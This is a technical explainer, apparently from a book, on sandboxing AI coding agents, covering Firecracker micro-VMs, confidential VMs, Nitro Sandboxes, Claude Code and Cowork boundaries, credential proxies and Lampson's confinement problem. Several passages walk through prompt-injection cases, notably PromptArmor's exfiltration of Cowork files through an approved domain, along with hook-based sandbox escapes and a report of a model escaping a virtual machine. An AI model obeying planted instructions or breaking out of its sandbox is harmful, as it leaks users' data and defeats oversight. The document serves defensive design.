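A general-purpose monitor has to emulate enough hardware to run almost any operating system. QEMU, a widely used one, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 emulated devices in 2020. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) described the much smaller monitor they had built at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand. Lambda originally gave each customer a traditional virtual machine and ran that customer's programs in separate containers inside it. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), the fixed-size machines were hard to fill efficiently, and customers wanted the service to scale faster than traditional virtual machines allowed. AWS began moving Lambda to Firecracker in 2018, giving each program its own micro-VM.

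Firecracker's 2020 version emulated only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, and it couldn't boot Windows without major changes. The whole monitor was about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. "Micro" has no formal definition, but it generally refers to having few devices, a small monitor and a fast start. The term doesn't imply a small workload, and a micro-VM can have many gigabytes of memory.

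Agache and colleagues gave the guest a disk instead of a shared folder for security, because file systems are large and complex. Firecracker still relies on the host's Linux for scheduling, memory management and storage, and on KVM, which adds another 120,000 lines of code. They acknowledge that this means a user has to trust more code, but it let them avoid rewriting components that take decades to get right.

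The jailer adds a second barrier around the monitor. Before the guest starts, it gives the Firecracker process its own process and network namespaces and a nearly empty view of the host's files, and removes its administrator rights. It also installs a seccomp filter. In 2020 this filter allowed 24 system calls, with further checks on their arguments, and 30 device-control operations, most of them for KVM. Containers use the same mechanisms, but here they confine one small program with predictable needs, so the filter can be far stricter than one around a coding agent. An attacker who exploits a bug in the virtual disk gains control of this confined process and needs another flaw to get further. Without the jailer, as in Ghosh's setup for Tracekit Box, the attacker would have the rights of the user who started Firecracker.

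AWS Lambda never shares a micro-VM between customers, but it reuses one for successive calls to the same program, for up to 12 hours. The program's memory persists between calls, which Agache and colleagues illustrate with a counter that goes up each time. If an agent platform reuses a micro-VM in this way, a malicious package from one task will still be there for the next. Isolating two tasks from each other requires a fresh micro-VM for each, even when both belong to the same user.

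### Start time and memory, in 2020 and now

Firecracker's developers reported that a micro-VM could start its application in less than 125 milliseconds, and that one host could create up to 150 micro-VMs a second. To compare virtual machine monitors, they timed 500 boots of a minimal Linux guest with 256 MB of memory and no network card. Once configured, Firecracker booted the guest about twice as fast as QEMU.

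Much of the speed came from the guest kernel. The standard Ubuntu kernel took an extra 900 milliseconds to start in the same test, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. A stock Linux image may therefore take much longer to start in Firecracker than the published figure.

Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for some Lambda requests, so AWS kept a few machines booted in advance. A formula from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average number needed:

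```
machines in reserve = new machines needed per second × seconds to create one
```

If agents need eight new micro-VMs a second and each takes 0.125 seconds to start, it is enough to prepare one at a time. If preparing an agent's environment takes five seconds, meeting the same demand requires preparing 40 at once.

Platforms now shorten startup with snapshots, which are saved copies of a machine that has already booted and loaded its software. AWS, in its hosted setup for Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, gives each session its own Firecracker machine for up to eight hours and deletes it when the session ends. Resuming one from a snapshot takes from under a second to several seconds. The 2020 figure was lower, but that test used a guest that did almost nothing. Unikraft, which sells micro-VM hosting, advertises cold starts and restores in under 10 milliseconds. The contents of the guest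 can affect startup time more than the monitor does, so it makes sense for buyers to time their own image.

Every micro-VM restored from a snapshot contains any credentials that were in memory at the time of the snapshot. VMs that start with identical random-number state can also generate identical keys unless the guest refreshes that state.

Firecracker's memory overhead was about 3 MB per virtual machine in 2020, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. These figures cover only the virtual machine monitor, not the memory assigned to the guest, which includes what its kernel uses. QEMU's overhead would have more than doubled the memory needed for one of Lambda's smallest programs, at 128 MB, but it would add only about 3% for a coding agent with 4 GB. Saving memory is therefore a weak reason to choose a small monitor for coding agents, and the reduced attack surface is a better one.

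Disk and network access were slower in a Firecracker guest than on the host. The guest could make about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and it got about a third of the host's network speed. The developers expected to improve both, so these numbers are probably out of date. Programs that mostly compute, or that read files already in the guest's cache, lose little speed.

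Compatibility is the other strength of this tier. Agache and colleagues found no Linux software that failed in a micro-VM, apart from programs that needed particular hardware. This is an advantage over gVisor, where some of Tencent's tests failed. The main problem is programs that use a graphics processor, because a micro-VM has so few devices.

### How much of the host's kernel a guest uses

The usual argument for micro-VMs is that they give hostile code fewer ways to reach the host's kernel. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, tested part of this argument by measuring how much of the kernel's code ran under each form of isolation.

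They compared ordinary Linux processes, Docker containers, gVisor and Firecracker on the same type of server. They ran four simple programs in each environment, for ten minutes per program. One calculated prime numbers, one streamed data over a network, one repeatedly requested memory, and one worked with files. A coverage tool recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines ran. To reduce noise, they excluded lines that ran no more often than on an idle machine.

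The table gives their totals, the number of system calls each platform could make to the host, and figures for the individual tests. The test figures are sums of the regions in the study's diagrams.

| | Ordinary process | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System calls allowed to the host, of about 350 | All | All but 44 | 53 | 36 |
| Kernel lines run: calculation | Not broken down | 72,000 | 78,000 | 50,000 |
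| Kernel lines run: network | Not broken down | 76,000 | 81,000 | 57,000 |
| Kernel lines run: memory | Not broken down | 72,000 | 77,000 | 53,000 |
| Kernel lines run: files | Not broken down | 72,000 | 79,000 | 63,000 |
| Kernel lines run in at least one test | 63,000 | 91,000 | 91,000 | 77,000 |

Firecracker could make only about an eighth as many different system calls as a container, but it still caused 85% as many lines of kernel code to run. It also ran about 23% more kernel code than an ordinary process with no isolation. One reason is that isolation itself needs kernel code. In the calculation test, Firecracker ran about 6,000 lines in KVM's main directory, and containers ran almost none of them.

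The number of times that code ran fell much more sharply. In the memory test, containers called one central memory function more than a million times, gVisor about 5,400 times and Firecracker about 3,700 times, mostly because the guest's kernel manages its own memory after startup. In the network test, the guest likewise handled most of the network protocol, while the host only forwarded packets.

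So a micro-VM still relies on the host's kernel. But the study doesn't show that micro-VMs are only slightly safer than containers.

The study's four programs were harmless, so it counted the code that normal work reached and not the much larger amount that hostile code could reach. The count therefore probably understates the difference between the tiers. An attacker looks for rarely used functions and strange arguments, and a container gives hostile code direct access to about 300 system calls. Agache and colleagues cite earlier research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which is the code that simple benchmarks mostly exercise.

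Hostile code in a micro-VM also has less control over the requests made to the host kernel. When the monitor reads blocks from a disk file, it runs some of the same host kernel code as a program in a container, but the hostile code chooses only the position and length of the read.

Later events are another reason not to treat the line count as a risk score. gVisor ran slightly more kernel code than containers in this study, yet the kernel flaws that affected ordinary containers in spring 2026 did not affect Google's gVisor service. Anjali and colleagues write that coverage from such small benchmarks only hints at a system's security, and that stronger claims would need richer workloads. Both products have also changed a great deal since early 2020.

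The study is most useful as a warning that operators of micro-VMs still have to update the host's kernel. A micro-VM still runs tens of thousands of lines of that kernel's code, including code that containers don't use.

### What a hostile guest can still attack

A micro-VM is meant mainly to keep the host safe even if an attacker has root in the guest and has replaced its kernel. The agent can therefore install packages, load kernel modules or start its own containers without changing the threat model, whereas giving an agent more rights in a container usually weakens the boundary. A flaw in the guest's kernel mainly endangers what is inside the guest.

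The first remaining target is the monitor, which has to process requests that hostile code can write. For example, CVE-2019-18960 was a buffer overflow in Firecracker's vsock device, an optional channel for messages between guest and host. It affected versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0, but only guests with the device were exposed. Firecracker is written in Rust, which prevents many such errors but didn't prevent this one.

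CVE-2026-1386, from January 2026, is a flaw in the jailer. A user on the host who could write to the jailer's folders could plant a link there, and the jailer, running as root, would overwrite a file of that user's choosing. A threat model that covers only attacks from the guest would miss this flaw. It resembles the runc flaws, in which a privileged setup program also trusted a folder that somebody else could change. Versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fix it.

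KVM is a more serious target because it runs inside the host's kernel. The jailer restricts what the Firecracker process can request from the kernel, but an attacker who exploits KVM controls the kernel and can ignore those restrictions.

The guest also shares physical hardware with the host and other guests, so side channels remain a risk, as with gVisor. Agache and colleagues recommend several defences, including turning off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets two threads share a processor core, and not sharing memory or files between guests. AWS used them all for Lambda. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a stricter policy for EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, under which different customers never share a core's threads or its nearest caches. A developer running one agent on a laptop can reasonably worry less about side channels, since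 stealing an exposed credential is far easier.

Finally, as with a container, the boundary doesn't protect any files or credentials that the user deliberately shares with the guest.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August 2026 finding by the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine did not contain a model with strong hacking skills. The finding does not establish how well a monitor with only a few devices would contain such a model, and most agents aren't trying to escape. But it does reduce the assurance that a virtual machine provides, because finding a flaw in an emulated device used to take a skilled specialist considerable time, and a capable model may now be able to do this during a session.

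The number of devices and the patch level therefore matter about as much as the name of the tier. A desktop virtual machine with a display, sound, USB and a shared clipboard exposes much more code to the guest than a Firecracker machine with a disk and a network card, although both have their own kernel. Anyone assessing a product should check which monitor it uses, which devices are attached, whether anything like the jailer confines the monitor, and how quickly updates reach the monitor and the host's kernel. AWS patches its Lambda servers by replacing the entire system image, then checks that every server has the patches. A company whose developers run micro-VMs on their laptops also has to keep every machine patched, but it controls those machines less closely.

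### Protecting the guest from the host

A micro-VM protects the host from the guest, but not the other way around. The host's kernel controls the second memory table, so a host administrator can read everything in the guest, including prompts and credentials. This matters to a bank that runs an agent on a cloud provider's servers, but hardly matters on a developer's own laptop.

A confidential virtual machine is designed for the bank's problem. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host's software can't obtain. AMD's SEV-SNP is one such technology, and AWS uses a separate key for each virtual machine that has it enabled. The processor can also produce a signed record of the software the guest started with, a process called attestation. The bank can keep its secrets in a separate service that releases them only to a guest whose record matches the one it expects.

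| | Micro-VM | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Code in the guest | Whoever controls the host |
| What it protects | The host and other guests | The guest's memory and secrets |
| What the user must trust | The processor, host's kernel and monitor | The processor and the trusted software in the guest |
| Attack that counts as a failure | Root in the guest reads a file on the host | The host's administrator reads the guest's memory |
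| Attack it doesn't claim to stop | The host's administrator reads the guest's memory | One program in the guest attacks another |

A confidential virtual machine normally gives the host the same protection from the guest as an ordinary virtual machine. Encrypting the agent's memory doesn't strengthen that protection, so it doesn't help a team worried about an agent damaging its host.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe Omega, a research system for running agents on a host that its users don't trust, in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. They assume that the attacker controls the host's operating system, network and storage, as well as the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. They also assume that the processor's protections work, and they exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. Excluding denial of service is hard to avoid, because whoever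 controls the host can always switch off the virtual machine.

Bodea and colleagues found that giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine scales poorly. Each machine took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one server. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, the median scheduling delay was twice as long as with containers. The 99th-percentile delay was 38 seconds, more than 22 times as long as with containers.

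Putting many agents in one confidential machine avoids most of that overhead, but by default the machine has no internal barriers of this kind, so a compromised agent could reach other agents' data. Omega uses privilege levels that AMD's processors enforce within the guest. A small trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages agents and checks their actions runs below it, and the agents run at the lowest level in separate sandboxes. Omega also extends the protection to Nvidia's confidential graphics processors, because encrypting ordinary memory doesn't protect a model's data while a graphics processor is using it.

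Omega therefore needs isolation in both directions, and the second direction takes extra work. Its developers report that it performed about as well as a non-confidential deployment and stopped a range of attacks in a benchmark for agent tools. Because the developers ran these tests themselves on a prototype, the results show that the design is feasible but not how well it would withstand determined attackers.

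### Two modes in Nitro Sandboxes

AWS now sells both directions of protection as options in one product, Nitro Sandboxes, which it launched on 9 November 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). A customer who runs containers on Kubernetes can add one line to a configuration file to have AWS run a pod (a group of one or more containers) in its own small virtual machine.

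A customer who starts a micro-VM inside a rented virtual machine normally needs nested virtualization, which tends to be slower and which some providers don't offer. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* that AWS avoids this by running the sandbox beside the customer's virtual machine, directly on its Nitro hypervisor. Like Firecracker, Nitro reduces the code that shares a processor with customers, but it does so by moving network and storage functions to separate computers within the same server. This leaves the hypervisor mainly to divide up processors and memory.

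In isolated mode, the customer trusts the machine that launched the sandbox but not the code in the sandbox. This is the usual arrangement for model-written commands. In confidential mode, the customer also treats its own administrators as potential attackers. They can't read the sandbox's memory, and AWS's key service can withhold secrets until the sandbox proves which software it is running.

Nitro Sandboxes' confidential mode and Omega are both called "confidential", but their trust boundaries differ. In Nitro Sandboxes, the customer has to trust the Nitro hypervisor, because it enforces the separation and produces the proof. In Omega's threat model, the attacker controls the hypervisor. Reading an agent's memory through a compromised hypervisor would therefore break Omega's central promise, whereas in Nitro Sandboxes it would be the failure of a trusted component.

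AWS argues that customers can trust the hypervisor because it designed Nitro to give its own staff no access to customers' data. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi also describes work to formally verify the hypervisor, which means proving mathematically that its code meets a specification. Such a proof is stronger evidence than ordinary testing, but it covers only the properties in the specification. Customers mainly worried about a rogue administrator in their own company will probably find AWS's approach sufficient, but those who need protection from the cloud provider itself will want the processor to enforce it.

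The sandboxes cost nothing extra, but InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists a maximum of five per virtual processor, so a machine with 16 virtual processors can hold at most 80. They can't use a graphics processor directly, and on machines with simultaneous multithreading (SMT) they get only half the computing power. This may be to prevent side channels, which is why AWS turned off SMT on its Lambda servers.

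Neither mode restricts what the agent sends over the network, as Cross points out. This matters particularly in confidential mode, where the sandbox may receive valuable secrets after proving which software it runs. The proof doesn't cover the text that the model reads afterwards, so if text on a web page leads the agent to send its data to a stranger, the proof remains valid and the agent still has the secrets.

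## Deciding which parts of the agent go inside the boundary

A micro-VM protects the host only from the programs that run in it. If a product runs shell commands in a micro-VM but runs its file editor on the laptop, an attacker who can misuse the editor can reach the laptop without breaking out of the micro-VM. Two products can therefore use the same kind of isolation and protect different things.

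An agent has six parts to place:

- The agent loop holds the session text and decides whether each tool call may run.
- Shell commands include every further program they start.
- Built-in file and web tools are, in Claude Code, functions inside the agent loop.
- Hooks are commands that the agent loop runs automatically at certain moments, for instance when the user submits a prompt. They are separate from Git's hooks but carry a similar risk.
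- Local MCP servers are separate programs on the user's machine.
- Credentials include the key for the model provider and any tokens for other services.

### Sandboxing each command

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The file and web tools follow permission rules that the agent loop itself checks. Anthropic points out that the two sets of rules can differ. If a user adds a folder of keys to the sandbox's `denyRead` list, a shell command can't read it, but Claude's own Read tool still can. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. Hooks, local MCP servers and small helpers, such as the command that fills in the status line, run with the user's full access.

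A sandboxed command could escape indirectly by editing a settings file to add a hook, which Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, its list of MCP servers and similar files, even inside the workspace. The user can't exempt any of these files individually.

That protection doesn't help if the hook is already in the project when the developer downloads it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in how Claude Code handled a folder before the user had agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, so a hook an attacker had put in the repository ran before the trust prompt appeared. The command sandbox didn't contain the hook because hooks run outside it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the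 user's consent before reading or running a project's settings. A user who accepts the prompt without looking still gives the project's hooks full access.

Many agent products share this design, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance treats three controls as mandatory: limits on network connections, no writes outside the workspace, and no writes to agent configuration files anywhere. It also recommends sandboxing hooks, MCP servers and file tools, but doesn't require it. So a per-command sandbox with protected settings files can be a reasonable minimum when someone is watching the agent.

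### Why unattended runs need a wider boundary

Anthropic says the command sandbox alone is "not sufficient for fully unattended runs" because it restricts only shell commands. When a user is present, permission prompts provide some check on the agent's other parts, but the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option removes nearly all of them.

Suppose a developer leaves the agent running overnight with this option, and a project file contains planted instructions. If the model follows them, it might use the Edit tool to change a script in another project, or call an MCP server that can delete database records. The sandbox doesn't apply to either action because neither is a shell command.

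The option also weakens the sandbox around shell commands. Anthropic explains that Claude can then rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without approval. Commands can also connect to unapproved hosts unless a strict allow-list is on. Even in ordinary use, a rule that approves `curl` commands, which transfer data over the network, also approves rerunning them outside the sandbox, which the rule's author may not have intended.

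Anthropic requires an outer boundary for the skip option but not for auto mode, because a classifier reviews the actions in auto mode. But the classifier missed most of the ambiguous actions in the independent evaluation, so an outer boundary is worth having in both cases.

### Wrapping the whole process

The developer can get that outer boundary by running Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime uses the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions as the command sandbox but applies them to the entire Claude Code process, so hooks, file tools and local MCP servers inherit them. The isolation is still process-local, but a local MCP server can no longer write outside the permitted folders.

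The wider boundary has to be looser in places because the agent loop must connect to the model provider and write to its configuration folder, `~/.claude`. The runtime applies one set of rules to the whole process, so every command in the session can do both. Hostile code could plant a hook in that folder, and the hook would run unrestricted if the developer later launched Claude Code without the runtime. Anthropic advises users to deny writes to the files from which Claude Code loads settings.

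The loop's key for the model provider is also inside the boundary, where hostile code may be able to read it. A developer can reduce both problems by running the command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, so that shell commands get fewer rights than the loop that starts them.

### How Claude Cowork's agent loop left the virtual machine

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on users approving commands. In the first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. The virtual machine could access only the workspace and a `.claude` folder on the host.

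This arrangement also ruled out the unsandboxed reruns that Claude Code allows. According to Anthropic, Cowork's first version had no outer process that could grant an exception.

The drawback was that if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent loop failed too, and Claude couldn't help the user find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the file and web tools now keep working when the machine is down, while shell commands return "workspace unavailable".

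Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some also had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases, so they could not run in the virtual machine at all. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators can disable them on company devices.

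### Did the move weaken Cowork's security?

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to the code the agent runs. It hasn't published any tests of this claim, so the only evidence for it is the design.

The claim holds for hostile code. If the model installs a malicious package, the package still runs in the guest and has to break out of it. But the file tools and web fetches are part of the loop, so they moved to the host too. Anthropic now limits them with what it calls an "application-layer permission system", meaning checks in its own software. This change makes four kinds of attack easier.

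Planted text might get past a file check by leading the model to open a link in the workspace that points to the user's login keys. In the first version, the tool ran in a guest that didn't contain the keys, but the host does, so the loop has to resolve the link before checking whether its target is permitted. Anthropic warns other developers about doing the check first.

A web fetch from the host comes from the user's own place on the network, so if the address checks have a flaw, planted text could lead the model to contact internal company servers. In the first version, the virtual machine's network filter would have been a further obstacle.

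A loop that runs outside the guest still has to process the output the guest returns. Hostile code in the guest could send malformed output to exploit a bug in the loop and take over a program that runs with the user's rights. Ghosh's host software therefore limits and checks every message from the guest. When the loop ran inside the guest, taking it over would have gained an attacker nothing outside the guest.

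The risk from **misuse of a local MCP server** probably changes the most. A server in the guest could damage only what the guest could reach, whereas one on the host has the user's full rights. The server needn't be malicious, because planted text can lead the model to misuse a legitimate one. LayerX's calendar attack on Claude Desktop's extensions worked this way.

A program outside the virtual machine can also once again, in principle, run a command on the host. The "workspace unavailable" message indicates that Cowork refuses shell commands when the virtual machine is down instead of running them on the host. But that refusal now depends on Anthropic's software, and a bug or a later version could change it.

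Moving the loop also improves security. In the first version, hostile code that gained root in the guest could have rewritten the agent loop, including its permission checks and its record of the session. To do that to a loop on the host, the code would first have to break out of the guest. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends separating the loop from the sandbox so that approvals, audit logs and the information needed to recover a session stay outside the sandbox. It describes running the loop inside as convenient for prototypes.

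"Minimal" is therefore a fair description if the attacker's code is running in the guest, but too generous if planted text leads the agent to misuse its own tools. Before the redesign, the virtual machine kept the whole agent away from files the user hadn't shared, unless the user had added connectors to other services. Now it restricts only code running in the guest, and Anthropic's own checks have to cover the rest. The redesign thus relies more on Anthropic's custom components, which have a worse record than the standard isolation tools.

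### Back together in the cloud

Most of this now applies only to older Cowork setups. Cowork runs in the cloud by default, and on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, the only tasks that still run on the user's device are those the user started there before 6 October 2026. In a cloud session, the agent loop and the code share a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends.

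Putting the agent loop inside the sandbox is less dangerous for the user in a cloud session because the sandbox is not on the user's computer. The session can still use local files, the browser and local MCP servers, but only through the Claude Desktop app while it is open. It can access only the folders the user has connected. Hostile code that took over the cloud sandbox could alter the loop and make it request anything the app offers, so the safety of the user's computer depends on the checks on those requests.

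Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for developers, and moved the loop and the session record out of the container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version that kept both in the same container as the code, so the session was lost if the container failed. The loop now treats a container failure as a failed tool call and can request a new container. Sessions also no longer wait for a container before the model starts work. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

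Security was another reason. In the early version, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as credentials, so an attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal them. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

### Giving MCP servers their own containers

MCP servers can have their own boundary instead of sharing the agent's or running unrestricted on the host. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents in a project's automated jobs, use separate containers inside a virtual machine. By default, everything in an automated job can read the same credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how GitHub divides up the job to avoid this.

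The agent runs in its own container. A trusted program called the MCP gateway runs in a second container, starts the MCP servers and is the only component with access to their credentials. A third container forwards requests to the model and holds the API key for the model. Hostile code in the agent's container can call an MCP server, but it can't read the server's token.

This adds components that have to be trusted. The gateway uses the virtual machine's Docker socket to start containers, so an attacker who took over the gateway could probably control the rest of that machine. But the gateway has a much narrower job than the agent and doesn't run code that a model wrote.

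### Adding the key outside the guest

GitHub's third container is an example of a credential proxy, a program outside the boundary that adds a key to requests as they leave. Docker's sandboxes use one on the host. Docker's *Manage credentials* gives enough detail to follow a request from an agent to its model provider:

1. The agent prepares the request. In the authentication header, the field that normally carries the key, it puts a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.
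2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the network policy allows the destination.
4. The proxy looks up the key for that destination, normally in the operating system's password store.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

The provider sees an ordinary request, and the key never enters the guest.

The fifth step takes extra work because web traffic is usually encrypted. The proxy has to decrypt the request, change it and encrypt it again, and programs in the guest have to accept the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then read everything in those requests, so it belongs on the list of trusted parts. Anthropic describes an alternative that avoids the decryption. The agent calls a tool, such as one for Git, and a service outside the boundary makes the authenticated request.

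For some services, the proxy has to change more than a header. Requests to AWS carry a signature calculated from the secret key and the request's contents, so a signature made with a placeholder key is invalid. Claude Code's proxy can recalculate the signature with the real key, according to Anthropic. It can't re-sign some requests, including streaming uploads, so those fail.

The proxy's settings also have to specify where each key may go. If a Claude Code user names no hosts for a key, the proxy will use it at every allowed destination, so it is safer to name them. Claude Code ignores such settings in a project's own files, because otherwise the author of a malicious project could have the user's key sent to a server they chose.

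Where the proxy inserts the real key also affects whether the agent can read it. An experimental Docker feature replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to an approved host. If that host stores and displays what it receives, the agent could read the real key there. Docker's usual method changes only the authentication header, which avoids most of this risk.

A credential proxy protects only the keys it manages. Code in the guest can still read a key stored in a `.env` settings file in the workspace. Docker also warns that some third-party agents store a real token in the sandbox if the user logs in there.

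### Using a key without having it

A proxy adds the key to any request that fits its rules, including requests from hostile code in the guest. During the session, that code can do anything that both the key and the proxy allow. If the key is a GitHub token with full rights to a project, for example, the code may be able to delete the project's branches. However, it can't copy the key to another machine or keep it after the session.

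Docker's handling of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign their work, shows the same limit. By default, the sandbox can contact the program on the host that holds the private keys. Docker's *Isolation layers* states that the keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask that program to authenticate or sign data. Hostile code could therefore sign a change to the source code in the developer's name, and the signature would still be valid after the developer deleted the sandbox.

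A threat model should therefore state two guarantees separately: that code in the guest cannot read the key, and that it cannot act with the developer's authority. A credential proxy can provide the first, but the second requires limits on what the key can be used for.

GitHub sets such limits by delaying the agent's changes. While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but can only propose changes, such as a new comment or pull request. After it exits, automated checks discard any kind of change that the workflow's author hasn't permitted and limit how many remain, for example to three pull requests. The checks also remove secrets and unwanted content. GitHub added this step because an agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues. The method suits jobs that run in the background, but it doesn't work when the agent needs to see the result of one change before it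 makes the next.

### Tokens for a single session

When a credential has to enter the guest, the usual precaution is a scoped token, which allows only certain actions and often expires soon. In Cowork's on-device design, the user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights for that session. Anthropic notes that this token can be revoked independently of the user's own, so cutting off a compromised session doesn't have to log the user out everywhere. In cloud sessions, the tokens expire within hours. Tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make those calls.

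In the setup described in OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, the sandbox receives an "environment key", which the agent's code can read but which can only be used to connect an environment to the service. The application's key, which can start sessions and run the model, stays outside the sandbox.

An attacker can copy a scoped token, but not a key behind a proxy, and may be able to use the token elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it. Revocation helps only after someone notices the theft, so a short lifetime matters more when nobody is monitoring for theft.

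Anthropic argues that narrow rights aren't enough either. Choosing them means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less reliable as models improve. Managed Agents therefore keeps the credentials for MCP tools in a vault. The agent calls these tools through a proxy, which uses a session token to find the right credential and then contacts the service, so even the agent loop never receives the credential.

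Managed Agents handles Git differently, using a project's access token to download the code and set up the connection for later updates. Anthropic says the agent never handles this token, but it doesn't explain what stops code in the sandbox from finding it in Git's settings, where such tokens are often stored. A team that copies the design should check whether sandboxed code can read the token.

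For most teams, the best arrangement is to put long-lived keys behind a proxy and let only short-lived, narrow tokens into the guest. The other placements depend more on the job:

| Part | Inside the boundary | Outside, on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | A flaw in the loop doesn't expose the host, but hostile code may alter the loop's checks and records | Checks and records survive an attack in the guest, but a flaw in the loop exposes the host |
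| Shell commands | They can damage only what the boundary lets them reach | They have the user's full rights |
| Built-in file and web tools | The boundary still limits them if their own checks fail | Their own checks are the only limit |
| Hooks | They inherit the restrictions, and some may stop working | A hook planted in a project can run with the user's full rights |
| Local MCP servers | They can't easily use programs on the host, such as databases | Planted text can lead the model to misuse them with the user's full rights |
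| Long-lived credentials | Hostile code can copy them and use them elsewhere | With a proxy, hostile code can use them during the session but can't copy them |
| Scoped session tokens | Hostile code can copy them, but they allow little and soon expire | The proxy needs another way to recognise the session |

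## Controlling network traffic and shared files

A credential proxy keeps the user's keys out of the guest, but the agent still needs the project files and usually some network access. Hostile code in the guest can use both. Without escaping the guest, a malicious package can send source code to a server the user has approved, or edit a script that the developer later runs on the laptop. A stronger isolation tier doesn't prevent these attacks, because they don't depend on a failure in the kernel, the virtual machine monitor or the processor.

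Anthropic warns that every sandbox option it documents, from the per-command sandbox to a dedicated virtual machine, can leak whatever the agent can read if it allows outgoing traffic, and leaves the code open to changes if it mounts the project as writable.

### The confinement problem

This difficulty is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but the program has to read its input, and it might pass that input to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

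A leak is also harder to notice than bad work. Lampson pointed out that a customer who gets wrong results can use them as evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Anthropic reports the same difficulty with agents: when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the call appears in the log only as successful and authorised.

Lampson listed seven possible leaks and sorted the routes they use into three kinds:

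- Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and another program can later read, such as a file in the owner's folder.
- Legitimate channels carry output that the program has good reason to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which could encode some of the customer's data.
- Covert channels were never meant for communication. A program could vary how hard it works the machine, for example, while another program measures the slowdown.

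For a coding agent, a shared workspace is a storage channel and a request to an approved server is a legitimate one.

Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson rejected this as impractical because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. Lampson proposed two weaker rules. Under transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined, unless it is trusted. Under masking, the customer determines what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer might calculate the bill from published prices, so that the program cannot affect the amount.

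Masking a covert channel can take a lot of resources, and Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a limit on how much information it can carry instead. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels slows it unreasonably.

How much a capacity limit helps depends on the size of the secret:

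```
time to leak = size of the secret in bits ÷ capacity in bits per second
```

At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes, while ten megabytes of source code would take about two and a half years. A rate limit can therefore protect a codebase but not a key, which is another reason to keep keys out of the guest.

### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

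The on-device version of Claude Cowork let its virtual machine contact only certain domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to call Anthropic's model. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that access to this domain was enough to get a user's files out (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace. According to Anthropic, the file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them through Anthropic's file storage service to the attacker's Anthropic account.

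Cowork's network proxy let the request through because the destination was on its list of allowed domains. Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". A domain name identifies whose servers a request goes to, but not whose account it acts on. A question to the model on the user's behalf and an upload to a stranger's account both go to `api.anthropic.com`.

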